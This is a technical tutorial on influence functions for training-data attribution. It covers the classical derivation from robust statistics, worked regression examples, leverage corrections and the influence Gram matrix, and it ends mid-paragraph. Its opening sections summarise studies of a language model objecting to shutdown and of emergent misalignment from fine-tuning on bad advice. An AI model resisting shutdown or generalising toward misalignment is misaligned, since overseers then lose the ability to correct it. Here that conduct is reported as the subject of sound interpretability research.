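# Influence functions for deep networks: the classical derivation, the influence Gram matrix, and why they break down for singular models

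## What influence functions estimate, and the mathematics they use

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until the network does well on a set of examples. An influence function is a formula that estimates how the trained model would change if one of those examples had counted for slightly more or slightly less. When a model does something unexpected, researchers use influence functions to investigate which training examples caused the behaviour and what would change without one of them.

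In principle, we can answer the second question by removing the example, retraining, and comparing the two models. But doing this for every example in a dataset of n examples takes n further training runs, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) calls computationally prohibitive for large datasets. One run per example may even be too few, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so two runs on identical data can give different models. To measure how removing a fifth of a dataset affected a language model, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, retrained it 12 times, with four initialisations and three orderings of the data. Retraining 12 times for each example in their dataset, which is small at 5,900 examples, would take 70,800 runs. An influence function needs no retraining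 because it is computed from derivatives of the loss at the parameters the first run produced.

### What researchers want from the estimate

Training data attribution means scoring training examples by their contribution to something a model does. One use is debugging. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) deliberately introduced a fault into a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They deleted 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one misjudged child, the four training children were each 30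 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

Safety researchers face a harder problem. When a language model objects to being shut down, it might be splicing together passages from its training text or drawing on some richer model of the world, and researchers can't tell which from the reply alone. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the training text that most influenced one such reply. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In a model with 52 billion, the top passage was a story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. The team took this and similar cases as evidence of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a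 fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply while the influence scores came from the pretrained model, and the search covered only a fraction of the pretraining text.

More recently, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that influence scores computed for a single reply are biased toward training text that superficially resembles it. They replace the reply with a concept, a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks a trait such as "evil", and estimate how each training example affects the activation along that direction. Their main test was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad data (wrong medical advice, insecure code) makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They removed the top-ranked fine-tuning examples, retrained the model, and had another language model grade the result. Concept scores beat ordinary influence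 scores on all four datasets, but the advantage did not carry over cleanly to real data. On a corpus of human-written assistant conversations, the best results came from a method that uses no gradients and needs far less compute.

Paulo and colleagues asked whether all bad advice contributes equally to the same phenomenon. A model fine-tuned on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the fifth of the examples with the highest influence scores lowered that rate to about 40%, removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it. The scores therefore carry information about which examples matter, though a five-point drop is modest if the goal is to fix the problem by filtering.

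Influence functions are one of several families of attribution methods. Others score a training example by how closely its wording, or the internal state it produces in the model, resembles the query. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and found low agreement between families. This does not show which family is right. But unlike a similarity score, an influence score is a definite prediction about a retrained model, so retraining can show it to be wrong.

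### A short history

Influence functions come from statistics. The jackknife estimates the variance and bias of an estimate by recomputing it with each observation left out in turn. Leaving an observation out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, proposed lowering the weight only slightly and taking the limit as the change goes to zero. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the same derivative, treating an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and asking how robust it is to small departures from the assumed model. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, showed how to calculate exactly how far a least-squares fit moves when one point is removed, without rerunning the regression for each point. In one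 of Cook's examples, which used employment figures for 1947 to 1962, deleting 1951 moved the fit most, although 1956 was the worst-fitting year by the usual scaled residual. Koh and Liang applied the method to deep learning in 2017, using algorithms that avoid forming the large matrix it involves. Before 2023, the largest models it had been tried on were image models with 300 million parameters; Grosse and colleagues then applied it to a model with 52 billion.

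### The loss surface

Write w for the model's parameters, a list of p numbers, and ℓ_i(w) for the loss on training example i, a measure of how badly a model with those parameters does on it. The training loss is the sum

L(w) = ℓ_1(w) + ℓ_2(w) + … + ℓ_n(w).

We can picture the training loss as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves the parameters downhill and ends at ŵ, the trained parameters.

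The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of first derivatives of L. It points in the direction in which L increases fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby, and the gradient there is zero. Even when ŵ is a local minimum, the gradient of a single example's loss at ŵ, written g_i, is usually not zero, but the g_i sum to zero over all the examples.

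The Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of L at ŵ, and it describes how L curves around that point. For certain directions v, multiplying by H only rescales v, so that Hv = λv. The number λ is an eigenvalue of H, and it is the curvature of L along v. L curves upwards steeply if λ is large and positive, gently if λ is small and positive, and downwards if λ is negative, as the ground does along a path over a mountain pass.

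An eigenvalue of zero means the loss has no curvature along the corresponding eigenvector. The kernel of H is the set of these flat directions, which H sends to zero. The range of H is the set of vectors that H can produce. Because the Hessian is symmetric, its range consists of everything perpendicular to the kernel, and these are the directions in which the loss curves. For example, a model with two parameters a and b and training loss L = a² has a loss surface shaped like a straight gutter. Its Hessian turns (a, b) into (2a, 0), so the kernel is the b-axis, which runs along the gutter, and the range is the a-axis, which runs across it.

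A Hessian H is invertible when its kernel contains only the zero vector, meaning that the surface curves in every direction, as in a bowl. The inverse H⁻¹ divides by each eigenvalue where H multiplies by it. The gutter's Hessian has no inverse because one of its eigenvalues is zero, and H⁻¹ would have to divide by it.

### Observables, example weights and the leave-one-out effect

An observable φ is the quantity whose change we want to predict. It can be any number that depends smoothly on the parameters. It is usually the loss on a query example, but Kowal and colleagues use the activation of a concept.

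Now give each training example a weight β_i and let training minimise β_1ℓ_1(w) + … + β_nℓ_n(w). Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. A weight of 0 removes an example and a weight of 2 amounts to including it twice. (Machine learning writers often call a network's parameters its weights; here the word refers only to examples.)

The leave-one-out effect of example i is the actual change in the observable on retraining without it, φ(ŵ₋ᵢ) − φ(ŵ), where ŵ₋ᵢ is the result of the second training run. The influence of example i is the derivative of the observable with respect to β_i, starting from ordinary training. When H is invertible, the requirement that the gradient of the weighted loss stay at zero leads to a closed formula:

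influence of example i on φ = −∇φ(ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) state the formula in exactly this form in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. The rightmost factor, g_i, is the direction in which example i's loss rises. Extra weight on the example pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the resulting movement of the parameters, which is larger in directions where the training loss has low curvature and smaller where the curvature is high. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the resistance of the other training points. The product with ∇φ then converts the movement into a change in the observable.

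For one query, we can compute H⁻¹∇φ once and then take its inner product with each g_i, so the most computationally demanding step does not grow with the number of training examples scored. That step is still difficult because the Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert directly.

### Signs and scales

Removing an example changes its weight β_i from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect on φ is the negative of the example's influence, +∇φᵀH⁻¹g_i. If φ is the loss on a query, a negative influence means that giving the example more weight would lower the loss, so the example is helpful for that query. A positive influence means the example is harmful.

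Not all published scores follow this rule. Koh and Liang flip the sign when they rank examples by helpfulness, and Kowal and colleagues write their concept formula without the leading minus. Grosse and colleagues describe adding an example, where most authors describe removing one. To first order, adding and removing an example differ only in sign, because a straight-line approximation has the same slope in both directions.

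Differences in scale cause more confusion than differences in sign. Koh and Liang average the losses, whereas the definition above sums them, and they perturb the average by adding ε times the loss of one example. Their Hessian is therefore n times smaller and its inverse n times larger, and removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n.

| | Summed loss | Averaged loss (Koh and Liang) |
|---|---|---|
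| Hessian | H | H/n |
| Influence of example i | −∇φᵀH⁻¹g_i | −n ∇φᵀH⁻¹g_i |
| Change in weight on removal | −1 | −1/n |
| Predicted effect of removal | ∇φᵀH⁻¹g_i | ∇φᵀH⁻¹g_i |

The factors of n cancel in the last row, so the two conventions give the same prediction. Adding the same constant λ to the diagonal of both Hessians makes the predictions differ, because adding λ to the averaged Hessian has the same effect as adding nλ to the summed one.

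The formula can be checked by hand on the average of five numbers, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The model has one parameter w, and the loss for each number x_i is ½(w − x_i)². The training loss is lowest at the mean, ŵ = 4. Each loss has second derivative 1, so H = 5, and the gradient for the last number is 4 − 10 = −6. With w itself as the observable, the influence of the 10 is 6/5 = 1.2, so the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 1.2 without it. (Jaeckel's memorandum contains this one-parameter version of the formula, in which inverting H is ordinary division.) The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the actual leave-one-out effect is −1.5. The predicted drop is too small because the formula extends the slope at full weight to weight zero, while the true curve steepens as the weight decreases. For a mean of n numbers, the true effect is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, so with a thousand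 numbers the discrepancy is about a tenth of one percent.

The calculation worked because 5 has an inverse. Cook's regression formula similarly requires that the data determine every coefficient. Neural networks do not meet this condition, because different parameter values can give exactly the same network. Near the trained parameters, the loss surface is therefore flat in at least some directions, like the gutter, and its Hessian H has no inverse there. Kreer and colleagues object to the classical formula for this reason. The influence scores for language models described above all replace H with another matrix.

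## Deriving the formula from robust statistics

### An estimator as a function of a distribution

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data are wrong. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, estimated that wrong values usually make up 5 to 10% of a dataset. To measure how much a single wrong value can distort an estimate, Hampel treated an estimator as a function T of a probability distribution F. The mean, for example, takes a distribution and returns its average. The sample mean is the same function applied to the distribution that puts a mass of 1/n on each of the n observations.

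Now take a small share ε of the mass from everywhere in F and put it all on one value x. If δ_x stands for the distribution with all its mass at x, the new distribution is (1 − ε)F + εδ_x. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate moves as this happens:

IF(x) = lim (T((1 − ε)F + εδ_x) − T(F)) / ε, as ε goes to 0.

For a distribution with mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx, so IF(x) = x − μ. This is unbounded, so a single value far enough from μ can move the mean any distance.

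For the median, suppose F has density f and median m, and put the extra mass ε at a point x above m. The new median t has half the total mass below it, and none of that is added mass, so (1 − ε)F(t) = ½. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives −½ + f(m) · dt/dε = 0, so the influence is 1/(2f(m)). A value below the median has the same influence with a minus sign. The size of the influence does not depend on how far x is from the median. For a standard normal distribution, the influence is about 1.25 whether x is 2 or 2,000.

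Hampel illustrated the contrast with a much-copied dataset on two sleeping drugs, which records how much more sleep each of ten patients gained from one drug than from the other. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. Removing the tenth lowers the mean from 1.58 to 1.24 hours but leaves the median at 1.3.

Bounding an estimate's influence function can increase its variance. The University of British Columbia lecture notes *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* give a heuristic argument that the variance of an estimate is roughly its average squared influence divided by n. On standard normal data that average is 1 for the mean and 1.57 for the median, so the median is noisier when the data are uncontaminated. The median's bounded curve also somewhat overstates its robustness. Croux (1998) proved that the median's influence measured on a sample does not converge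 to the theoretical curve as the sample grows, and concluded that the median is less robust to single outliers than statisticians commonly believed. Convergence fails because the sample median moves across the gap between neighbouring observations, and that gap multiplied by n stays random however large n is.

### Estimators that minimise a loss

The mean minimises the average squared distance to the data, and the median minimises the average absolute distance. More generally, let T(F) be the parameter vector w that minimises the average of a loss ℓ(X, w) when X follows F. At the minimum the average gradient is zero. After a mass of ε moves to x, the new minimiser w_ε satisfies

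(1 − ε) · (average of ∇ℓ(X, w_ε) over F) + ε∇ℓ(x, w_ε) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The average gradient is zero at the original minimum, so the term that comes from differentiating (1 − ε) drops out. What remains is A · dw/dε + ∇ℓ(x, w) = 0, where A is the second derivative of the average loss. Hence

IF(x) = −A⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, T(F)).

Since A does not depend on x, the influence function has the same shape as the gradient of the loss. Hampel used this fact to design new estimators by choosing the influence function first. The gradient of the squared loss grows with distance, unlike that of the absolute loss. The Huber loss is quadratic up to a cutoff and linear beyond it, so the influence of a value stops growing at the cutoff.

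If F is the empirical distribution of the training sample, A is H/n and the formula becomes −nH⁻¹g_i. The factor n is the same difference in scale that arises with Koh and Liang's averaged loss. The influence per unit of weight is −H⁻¹g_i.

We don't need an underlying distribution to study particular examples in a particular dataset. Cook (1986) suggested that the influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for studying changes in the weights of individual cases, because it depends on a function of the true distribution. We can get the same formula by working with the weights directly.

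### The derivation with example weights

Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influence Diagnostics under Self-concordance*, credit the closed formula to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). To derive it, write G(w, β) for the gradient of the weighted training loss:

G(w, β) = β_1∇ℓ_1(w) + β_2∇ℓ_2(w) + … + β_n∇ℓ_n(w).

Assumption 1 (smooth loss) is that every ℓ_i has continuous second derivatives near ŵ. The derivation needs this because it differentiates G, which already contains first derivatives. The sample median violates this assumption. It minimizes a sum of absolute distances, which is piecewise linear, so the second derivative is zero between the observations and does not exist at them.

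Assumption 2 (exact stationary point) is that training has ended at a point ŵ where the gradient is exactly zero, so G(ŵ, 1) = 0. Here 1 is the list of weights all equal to one.

Next we find how this zero moves when the weights change. With a single parameter, we can plot G against w as a curve that crosses zero at ŵ with slope H. Raising β_i a little adds a small multiple of ∇ℓ_i to the curve, which shifts it up or down and moves the crossing to a nearby point. The steeper the curve, the less the crossing moves. If the slope at ŵ were zero, the curve might only touch the axis, and a small shift could then remove the zero or split it in two. The implicit function theorem extends this to p parameters, where the slope becomes the matrix of derivatives of G with respect to w, which is the Hessian.

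Assumption 3 is that the Hessian H is invertible, meaning that it has no zero eigenvalues. The theorem then guarantees that for all weights β close enough to one, G has exactly one zero ŵ(β) near ŵ, and that ŵ(β) is differentiable in β.

We can now differentiate the equation G(ŵ(β), β) = 0 with respect to β_i. The weight enters the equation twice, once directly as the multiplier of ∇ℓ_i and once through ŵ(β). At β = 1 the two contributions give

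g_i + H · ∂ŵ/∂β_i = 0, and so ∂ŵ/∂β_i = −H⁻¹g_i.

The chain rule then converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the observable:

∂φ(ŵ(β))/∂β_i = −∇φ(ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

This is the formula for influence. If φ is the loss on another training example j, then ∇φ is g_j, and computing the influence for every pair of examples gives a matrix.

The algebra so far would also describe how a saddle point moves, but training is unlikely to end at one. To read the result as a prediction about training, we must assume that ŵ is a minimum.

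Assumption 4 is that ŵ is a local minimum and that training on slightly different weights would end at ŵ(β). If ŵ is a local minimum and H is invertible, all the eigenvalues of H are positive. They stay positive when the weights change slightly, so ŵ(β) is a local minimum too. Whether a new training run would end there depends on the training algorithm as well as the loss. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) states the usual condition, that the loss has a single minimum and training finds it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients meets this condition. Kreer and colleagues define ŵ(β) only within a neighbourhood of ŵ, so their version describes how that minimum moves, regardless of where a new training run might end. Non-identifiable parameters violate Assumption 3, the condition that makes the solution near ŵ unique.

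### From reweighting to removal

The derivation considers a tiny change in an example's weight, but removing the example changes its weight from 1 to 0. Hampel described the method as making infinitesimal changes and "extrapolating them back to finite samples". Mlodozeniec and colleagues write removal as gradually increasing a quantity ε from 0 to 1/n. The linear estimate then has an error of order ε². If the rest of the problem stays fixed as n grows, the error falls as 1/n² and the effect of removal falls as 1/n. With few examples, the error can be larger than the predicted effect.

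As an example, we can fit the line y = wx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4), with a loss of ½(y_i − wx_i)² on each point. The second derivatives add up to H = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and the training loss is lowest at ŵ = 17/14, or about 1.214. At x = 3 the fitted value is 3.643 and the residual is 0.357, so g_3 = −3 × 0.357 = −1.071. The formula predicts that removing the third point will change w by g_3/H = −0.077. But the other two points lie exactly on y = x, so removing the third lowers w to 1, a change of −0.214, which is nearly three times the prediction.

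All four assumptions hold in this example. The loss is a parabola with one minimum, and its Hessian is a positive number. The whole error comes from extending a slope too far, as it did for the mean of five numbers. If the third point has weight β, the fitted slope is

ŵ(β) = (5 + 12β)/(5 + 9β),

and its derivative with respect to β is 15/(5 + 9β)². That is 0.077 at full weight and 0.6 at zero weight, so the fit becomes almost eight times as sensitive to the point on the way to removing it.

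The denominator 5 + 9β, which is the Hessian of the weighted loss, explains why. The third point supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature, so removing it leaves only 5, but the formula still divides by 14. In linear regression the leverage of example i is h_i = x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the fit at x_i depends on that example alone. The third point's leverage is 9/14. Dividing the prediction by 1 − 9/14 gives −0.214, which is exactly right, and the same correction works for the other two points.

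| Point removed | Leverage | Predicted change in w | Prediction ÷ (1 − leverage) | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | +0.015 | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | +0.061 | +0.086 | +0.086 |
| (3, 4) | 9/14 | −0.077 | −0.214 | −0.214 |

The third point's residual from the fitted line is only 0.357, because the point has pulled the line towards itself. Its residual from the line through the other two points is 1. The influence formula uses the smaller residual, which is 5/14 of the larger one. Hampel noted that an observation's total influence on a regression is its residual multiplied by an "influence of position", and gave the example of a single astronomical observation from antiquity, far from all the modern ones. Such a point may be the most valuable in the dataset or the most doubtful, and we can't tell from its residual alone how much the fit depends on it.

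The correction is exact for linear regression with any number of parameters. Newton's method minimises a function by jumping to the minimum of the quadratic that matches its gradient and curvature at the current point. Start at ŵ and take one such step on the loss without example i. The full gradient at ŵ is zero, so the gradient without example i is −g_i. The Hessian without it is H − H_i, where H_i is the Hessian of example i's own loss. The step is therefore

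(H − H_i)⁻¹ g_i,

where the influence formula has H⁻¹g_i. With squared loss the function really is quadratic, so one step lands on the retrained parameters. In that case H_i = x_ix_iᵀ, and a standard identity for inverses, the Sherman–Morrison formula, reduces the step to H⁻¹g_i/(1 − h_i).

The size of the extrapolation also depends slightly on how we describe removal. In *Estimates Viewed as Functionals*, deleting one of n observations corresponds to a mixture with ε = −1/(n − 1). Extrapolating linearly to this ε multiplies the weight-based prediction by n/(n − 1). The resulting prediction is exact for a mean, but in the three-point regression it is −0.115, still only about half the true change.

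### Many parameters and groups of examples

The leverages in ordinary linear regression add up to the number of parameters p, so their average is p/n. With 500 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average leverage is one half, and the formula typically predicts about half the true effect. When p equals n, every leverage is 1 and the model passes through every point. The correction would then divide by zero, because the examples left after removing one no longer determine the parameters.

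Removing several examples at once makes the error larger. The predicted effect on an observable is the sum of the predictions for the individual examples, which ignores how much removing the whole group reduces the curvature. Suppose the three-point dataset contained (3, 4) twice. The Hessian would be 23 and the fitted slope 1.261. Removing one copy changes the slope by −0.047 (predicted −0.028), and removing both changes it by −0.261 (predicted −0.057). While one copy remains, it keeps the slope close to its original value, so removing the other has little effect. Removing k identical copies, each with leverage h, has 1/(1 − kh) times the predicted effect. Here that factor is 1.6 for one copy and 4.6 for two.

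Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, proved a matching result for classifiers such as logistic regression, with the Newton step in place of the true effect. On each of five real datasets, they also trained a regularised logistic regression, chose 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained without each group. To make most of the groups hard cases, they chose examples that shared a feature, clustered together or all had a strong influence on the same test point. The predictions were often far too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. They still ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

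Koh and colleagues split the error into the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step, and the gap between the Newton step and retraining. The second gap was small on most of the datasets, so most of the error came from using the old Hessian after removing the group, as in the three-point example. They could not explain theoretically why the rankings held up so well. They constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs, and left open why the estimates do better on real datasets.

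A likely answer comes from Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. If most examples have similar leverage, all the predictions are too small by about the same factor, and dividing everything by a common factor leaves the ranking unchanged. Their rescaled influence function replaces H⁻¹g_i with the Newton step for removing example i alone, and predicts the effect of removing a group by adding these steps up. In logistic regression this requires only the division by 1 − h_i, with

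h_i = q_i(1 − q_i) x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i,

where q_i is the probability the model assigns to one of the two classes. The extra computation is negligible once H⁻¹ is available.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the ordinary and rescaled estimates on image, audio and spam classification, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. Two of the five models have roughly as many parameters as examples; the dog-versus-fish classifier has 2,048 parameters and 1,800 examples. The other three have three to five times as many examples as parameters. The rescaled estimates were close to the retrained values in nearly every case, whereas the ordinary ones were usually too small. On pictures of cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates ranked the groups in the wrong order because different ways of choosing the groups led to different correction factors. On a film-review task, the two methods agreed when examples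 far outnumbered parameters and diverged as the data shrank. Strong regularisation also brought them closer together, since a large penalty adds curvature that remains when examples are removed.

Adding up single-example corrections still ignores how the members of a group interact. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the resulting error for convex losses. For a group of k examples, the predicted effects from the rescaled estimate and from a joint Newton step differ by at most

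k²η(1 + 2C)(γ + Csδ), provided that k ≤ 1/(2δC).

In logistic regression C is at least 1/(1 − h_i) for every example, so it is large when any leverage is close to 1. The number s bounds the size of any single gradient, measured by the square root of g_iᵀH⁻¹g_i, and η bounds how strongly the observable depends on the directions that any one example constrains. The last two numbers, γ and δ, measure the overlap between different examples. They are small when the directions in which examples pull the parameters are nearly perpendicular, as random directions in many dimensions are.

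For linear regression on random Gaussian data with somewhat more examples than parameters, this makes the rescaled estimate a good match for the Newton step as long as k is well below n/√p. An earlier bound for ordinary influence functions applies only when k is below roughly n/p². With a million examples and 100 parameters, the first limit is 100,000 removals and the second is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem does not cover the removal of both copies of (3, 4), because δ is then at least 9/23 and C at least 23/14, which limits k to at most 0.78. Adding the two rescaled estimates gives −0.093, which is better than −0.057 but still far from −0.261. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested only logistic regression. Their method corrects the extrapolation but still needs the inverse of the Hessian, so the formula is no easier to apply to a large network.

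### How much data the formula needs

The weight-based derivation takes the dataset as fixed, whereas the original definition describes influence in a population with distribution F. Fisher and colleagues bounded the difference between the influence computed from a finite sample and the population influence. They assume a convex loss with a unique minimum, gradients and Hessians without extreme outliers, and a curvature that does not change too quickly as the parameters vary. Logistic regression on bounded data satisfies these assumptions if its population Hessian is invertible.

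Let H* be the Hessian of the average loss over the population, μ* its smallest eigenvalue, and G* the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients. The bound depends on an effective dimension p*, defined as the trace of H*⁻¹G*. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, the two matrices are equal and p* is simply the number of parameters. In other cases it can be much smaller or much larger. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a chosen failure probability, the squared difference between the sample influence and the population influence is at most a constant times

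R²p*² log³(p/δ) / (μ*n),

where R limits how fast the curvature can change. Fisher and colleagues weight the difference by H*, so that changing the units of the parameters does not change its size. The error falls in proportion to 1/n, and the raw number of parameters matters only through a logarithm. But the guarantee begins only once n exceeds a multiple of R²p*/μ*, again up to logarithms.

A second theorem in the same paper covers the extrapolation. It bounds the difference between the derivative and the actual movement of the parameters, per unit of mass, when a share ε of the loss moves to a single example. This bound goes to zero as n grows and ε shrinks. The theorem requires ε to be at most a multiple of √μ*. As μ* approaches zero and the loss surface becomes nearly flat in some direction, the required sample size grows without limit and the largest allowed ε shrinks to zero.

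## The influence Gram matrix in regular models

For every pair of training examples i and j, we can predict how removing i would change the loss on j. These predictions form an n × n matrix K with entries

K_ij = g_iᵀ H⁻¹ g_j.

The influence of example i on example j's loss is −K_ij. Removing either example should raise the loss on the other if K_ij is positive and lower it if K_ij is negative.

The properties below hold when H is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are positive. A model is usually called regular if its Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter value (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025, *The Loss Kernel*). The Fisher information matrix is the average of ggᵀ over data drawn from the model itself, where g is the gradient of the negative log-likelihood. If a regular model is correct and there is enough data, H/n is close to this matrix, so H is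 positive definite too.

### Why K is a Gram matrix

A Gram matrix is the table of all inner products of a list of vectors, so its entry in row i and column j is z_iᵀz_j. To write K this way, we need a square root of H⁻¹. Since H is symmetric, it has p perpendicular eigenvectors v_1, …, v_p of length one, with eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_p. Let H^(−1/2) be the matrix with the same eigenvectors and the eigenvalues 1/√λ_k, which are real numbers because every λ_k is positive. Applying it twice gives H⁻¹. With z_i = H^(−1/2)g_i, we get

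K_ij = g_iᵀ H^(−1/2) H^(−1/2) g_j = z_iᵀz_j.

Near its minimum, the training loss is shaped like a bowl, usually stretched in some directions. If we rescale the parameters so that the bowl becomes round, with curvature 1 in every direction, the gradient of example i's loss becomes z_i, and K contains the ordinary inner products of these gradients.

Like every Gram matrix, K is symmetric and positive semidefinite. For any numbers c_1, …, c_n, the sum of c_i c_j K_ij over all pairs is at least zero, because it equals the squared length of c_1z_1 + … + c_nz_n. So if we add a small amount c_i to each example's weight, the formula predicts that c_1ℓ_1 + … + c_nℓ_n will not rise. In particular, giving every example in a group the same small extra weight never raises the group's predicted total loss.

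"Influence Gram matrix" is a descriptive name. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) calls nK the "modified Fisher kernel", where the factor n appears because Iba averages the Hessian. *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) uses "influence function kernel" for a closely related kernel built from gradients of the model's output. Some authors write "influence matrix", which in regression often means the matrix of leverages.

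### Properties, checked on three points

The regression of y = wx on the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4) has H = 14 and gradients 3/14, 12/14 and −15/14. Each entry of K is the product of two gradients divided by 14. Taking out the common factor 9/2744, or about 0.0033, leaves whole numbers:

| K ÷ (9/2744) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 16 | −20 |
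| (3, 4) | −5 | −20 | 25 |

The matrix is symmetric and equals 9/2744 times the Gram matrix of the numbers 1, 4 and −5. For any real c_1, c_2 and c_3, the sum of c_i c_j K_ij over i and j is therefore 9/2744 times (c_1 + 4c_2 − 5c_3)², which is never negative.

Every row of the influence Gram matrix sums to zero. The sum of row i is g_iᵀH⁻¹(g_1 + … + g_n), and the gradients add up to zero at an exact stationary point. Multiplying every example's weight by the same factor doesn't move the minimum, so the influences of all the examples on any one loss must cancel. Removing an example should therefore lower the total loss on the others by the same amount that it raises the example's own loss. A penalty on large parameters breaks this rule unless we count it as one more example. Stopping training early also breaks it.

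The rank of K is at most the number of parameters p, because the z_i are vectors with p components. The regression has one parameter, so every row of the table is a multiple of the first. Because each row of K sums to zero, the rank is also at most n − 1, even when p is larger than n.

The diagonal entry K_ii is the example's self-influence, the predicted rise in its own loss when we remove it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

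|K_ij| ≤ √(K_ii K_jj).

The squared influence between two examples is at most the product of their self-influences, so an example with little self-influence can't have much influence on another unless the other's self-influence is large. In the table the two quantities are equal (20² = 16 × 25), because with one parameter all the z_i lie on a single line.

The predictions have these properties, but the effects of actual retraining need not. Removing (3, 4) lowers the loss on (2, 2) by 0.092, while removing (2, 2) lowers the loss on (3, 4) by 0.059. The formula predicts a decrease of 0.066 in both cases. The self-influence of (3, 4) is 0.082, which is the predicted rise in its own loss when we remove it, but the loss rises by 0.436. About two fifths of the shortfall is because the formula underestimates the movement of w, as the leverage calculation showed. The rest is because the loss is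 curved and the formula uses only its slope at the old parameters.

### Changing coordinates

We could have fitted the same line with a different parameter, for instance u with w = eᵘ. More generally, let w = ψ(u), where ψ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and let J be its matrix of first derivatives at the minimum. By the chain rule, each gradient becomes Jᵀg_i. The Hessian becomes JᵀHJ plus a term that contains the second derivatives of ψ multiplied by ∇L. At the minimum ∇L is zero, so the extra term disappears, and

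(Jᵀg_i)ᵀ(JᵀHJ)⁻¹(Jᵀg_j) = g_iᵀ J J⁻¹ H⁻¹ (Jᵀ)⁻¹ Jᵀ g_j = g_iᵀH⁻¹g_j.

K is therefore the same in both sets of coordinates. In the regression, J is 17/14, so switching to u multiplies each gradient by 17/14 and the Hessian by the square of 17/14, and these factors cancel in K. The argument requires the gradient of the full training loss to be zero. If training stops before that, the extra term remains and K depends on the choice of coordinates.

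### The trace and the number of parameters

The trace of K is the sum of its diagonal entries. Since K_ii is the predicted rise in example i's loss when we leave it out, the trace predicts the total gap between the leave-one-out loss and the training loss. We can rewrite it as

trace K = trace(H⁻¹S), where S = g_1g_1ᵀ + … + g_ng_nᵀ.

Suppose that the loss is a negative log-likelihood, −log p(x|w), and that the model is well specified, meaning that some parameter value w* gives the true distribution of the data. Then H and S estimate the same matrix. Differentiating −log p twice gives

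∇²(−log p) = (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ − (∇²p)/p.

The last term averages to zero over data from the model, because its average is the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1. So the average Hessian equals the average of ggᵀ, and both are the Fisher information at w*. As n grows with p fixed, H/n and S/n both approach the Fisher information, so H⁻¹S approaches the p × p identity and the trace of K tends to p.

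Iba states that the non-zero eigenvalues of K are the same as those of H^(−1/2)SH^(−1/2), so a well-specified model has p of them and each tends to 1. If the model is misspecified, the trace can converge to a value other than p. Takeuchi's information criterion, a formula for comparing models, uses this trace to correct the training loss for overfitting. The trace is also the sample version of the effective dimension p* in the bound by Fisher and colleagues.

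Since the leverages in linear regression also add up to p, it is tempting to think of self-influence as another name for leverage. If the noise has variance σ² and r_i is the residual of example i, the exact relation is

K_ii = (r_i²/σ²) h_i.

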